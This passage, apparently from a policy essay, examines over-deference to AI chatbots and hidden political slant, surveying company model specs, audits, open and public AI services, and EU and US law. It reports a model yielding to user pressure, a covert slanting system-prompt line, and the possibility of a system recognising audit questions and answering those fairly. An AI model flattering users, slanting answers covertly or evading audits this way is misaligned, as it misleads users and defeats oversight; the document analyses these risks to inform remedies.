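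Making users click for an answer probably adds too little friction to limit over-deference. In the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people with no money at stake hardly ever declined to answer, whether they had to request the AI's advice or it appeared automatically. Feedback is more promising. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected more faulty advice when they had both feedback and a reward for accuracy, and Jones and colleagues found that people adjusted to an adviser's track record only when they learned the right answers. A chatbot could tell a user a week later that its prediction was wrong, but it can't do this for questions whose answers nobody ever checks.

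### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

OpenAI's Model Spec and the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 describe how each company wants its models to behave. Both documents cover over-deference and slant.

OpenAI wants its models to help users make their own best decisions and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. Anthropic goes into more detail about dependence. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code without wanting to learn programming, and it wants Claude to help people think better by their own standards. Neither company sets a measurable target for independent thinking, such as how often users should open a source.

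On disputed questions, both companies want balance by default, without treating weak evidence as equal to strong evidence. Anthropic compares Claude's position to that of a judge or civil servant, and wants it to generally keep its opinions on divisive political issues to itself. Businesses that build products on Claude can change some of these defaults, so their users may not get the balance that Anthropic describes.

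OpenAI tells its models not to pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal of their own. Anthropic lets Claude consider whether its conduct could cause the company legal, financial or reputational harm, but otherwise wants it to give Anthropic's interests no special weight. For example, if Claude would help a journalist with a critical story about another company, it should also help with one about Anthropic.

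The constitution also tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. A model that reliably did so might refuse a rogue employee's order to mislead voters. It would offer less protection against the company's leaders, who can rewrite the constitution and train a new model.

There is some independent evidence on whether models follow such documents. In *SpecEval* (2025), Ahmed and colleagues tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 published statements about their behaviour, using other models as judges, and found compliance gaps of up to 20 per cent. The study predates Anthropic's constitution. Results from Alnasser and colleagues are also relevant to both companies' stated opposition to sycophancy, although their study was not designed to test compliance. GPT-5.2 rarely gave up a claim under pressure, but Anthropic's small model Claude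 Haiku 4.5 yielded to the user 26 percentage points more often than the average model.

### Exposing a hidden slant

Promises are of little use against a company that secretly breaks them, so outsiders need ways to find out. Each of the main proposals covers only some of the points at which a slant can enter:

| Remedy | What it could expose | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published system prompts | Slanted instructions | Slant from training data, post-training or search |
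| Outside audits of answers | Slant or refusals from any cause, on the subjects tested | Untested subjects, and who was responsible |
| Records of changes | When a prompt, model or filter changed, and who approved it | Slant that was there from the start |
| Several providers | One company's slant, if users compare answers | Slant that the providers share |
| Open models | Slant and refusals in the model itself | Undisclosed training data, and instructions that a website adds |
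| Public-interest systems | The choice of sources, if the operator publishes it | Slant in a model bought from a company |

Publishing prompts is the easiest of these remedies. Publishing a complete and current prompt would have exposed the instruction behind Grok's replies about South Africa. But users can't tell whether a published prompt is the one in use, and Willison found that xAI's published prompt history left out an important line. An outside body could keep a copy of every version, giving investigators a record that the company couldn't secretly edit. To investigate changes to the model itself, they would also need access to the old model so they could ask it the same questions.

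Audits can detect a slant without access to the company's systems, but they may miss a narrow one. Suppose a company slants its answers on one in every 1,000 subjects. An audit of 100 randomly chosen subjects has about a 10 per cent chance of including a slanted one, and the auditors would need about 3,000 subjects for a 95 per cent chance. They could improve their odds by concentrating on subjects in which the owner has an interest. A company might also recognise the auditors' questions and answer those fairly, as Volkswagen's software recognised emissions tests and made its cars run cleaner during them.

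Auditors also have to test the apps the public uses. Alnasser and colleagues sent their questions directly to the models, with their own one-line system prompt and no web search. That was sensible for comparing models, but an audit done this way would miss any slant in an app's instructions or in the pages it retrieves. *Sources of Truth* (2026) audited the citations that ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI summaries gave in answers about mental health. When the researchers also asked for a list of sources, ChatGPT's average rose from 27 citations to 37, while the other two hardly changed. The mix of source types changed only slightly, which is reassuring, because an audit would be of little use if such small changes in wording altered its results.

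### Rival, open and public systems

A choice of AI providers helps only people who compare answers. Lange proposes that users reconsider their deference when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, but two chatbots may agree on the same mistake. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) describes teams that could consult two AIs while answering questions. When a team's first answer was right, the AIs misled it only 1.7 per cent of the time overall, but more than 10 per cent when both gave a wrong answer. A second chatbot can therefore increase over-deference, even though it makes a single company's slant easier to notice.

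Anyone can download an open model and keep it, so its developer can't change that copy afterwards. Researchers can compare versions or train a model further, as Waight and colleagues did with Llama 2. But people can't read a model's weights to see what it learned or who wanted it to learn that, and anyone who copies an open model copies its slant too. Most users also reach such models through somebody else's website rather than running their own copy.

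Public institutions can build services that don't depend on advertising or subscriptions. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) evaluated an independent, government-funded service that answered questions about the European Union before a national referendum. Experts reviewed some of the answers that relied on a web search and objected to a source in over a third of them, nearly always because they didn't trust it or thought it had little to do with the question. Many of these answers were fluent and on topic. The service never cited the country's most widely used and most trusted news source.

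These problems arose mostly when the service searched the open web instead of a curated collection. Curation improves the sources but leaves more questions unanswered, and it gives the curators power over what people find out. A government that funds the service may also want a particular result in the referendum. The researchers want public services to measure how trustworthy their sources are and publish the results. Outsiders could then see which sources the curators left out, though they would still have to argue about whether the omissions were justified.

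### What the law covers

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to banning covert slant. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour, but only if the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A regulator might be able to prove actual or likely harm if a chatbot talked people out of cancer treatment, but would struggle to do so for a true but selective answer about an incinerator, especially if nobody could show that the answer had changed anyone's decision.

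The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, including the web domains they used most. This could reveal heavy use of a propaganda site, but it could not reveal much of the copied state media that Waight and colleagues found, because most of it was on less obvious sites. The Act's stricter rules for systems intended to influence elections do not yet apply and would probably not cover a general chatbot.

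The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, and to pay for independent audits. These rules can therefore cover a chatbot built into such a platform, as Grok is on X. But the Act doesn't ban a political slant or require companies to disclose one.

American law has larger gaps. Trump's order on "woke AI" covers only the AI that federal agencies buy. California prohibits using a bot to influence a vote while deceiving people about whether it is a bot, so a chatbot that identifies itself as AI can slant its answers without breaking that law. A company that advertised its chatbot as neutral and secretly slanted it might violate the federal ban on deceptive business practices. But regulators would have to prove what neutrality required, and the company could argue that the Constitution protects its political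 speech as it does a newspaper's. China regulates chatbots' political content much more closely, but it requires chatbots to slant their answers.

None of these laws gives users a general right to know that a company has deliberately slanted a chatbot's answers on a disputed question.

### Why users may reject the remedies

Remedies for over-deference require more work from users, who tend to prefer answers that spare them the effort. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, people were most satisfied with true answers, then with false ones, and least with refusals, even though they rated the false answers less accurate than the true ones. Unexplained refusals scored about 1.2 out of 5 for satisfaction. Adding a short reason raised that to 1.9 when refusals were rare, but made no significant difference when the AI refused four questions out of 18.

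Users also like features that make them less careful. In Zheng and colleagues' study, participants preferred the assistant whose questions led them to check less. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude's users gave higher-than-average approval to conversations with potential for distortion. Enríquez and colleagues argue that people may prefer validation to challenge, so a developer that aims to satisfy users can end up with a system that is bad for deliberation.

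A company that adds friction therefore risks losing customers to one that doesn't. *Learning from AVA* (2026) describes a chatbot for policy and development research that declines to answer when its documents don't support an answer. Most of the people interviewed welcomed this in high-stakes work, but one said they were "just going to go and use Google" if it kept happening. The risk grows as changing provider gets easier. Competition can therefore protect users from one company's slant while discouraging every company from making users stop and think.

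Caution may reduce user satisfaction less than companies fear. Participants in Nahar and colleagues' study gave an average satisfaction rating of 3.38 to an AI that never refused and 3.21 to one that occasionally refused and explained why. Hospitals and law firms also have reason to pay for a more cautious system, because they bear the consequences of its mistakes. Someone who asks a free chatbot about a drug dose bears them too, but may not think about them when choosing an app.

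A rule that applied to every company would remove the competitive disadvantage. Regulators would then have to decide which questions need a warning or a pause. If they chose too many, people would learn to click through the warnings and pauses without reading.
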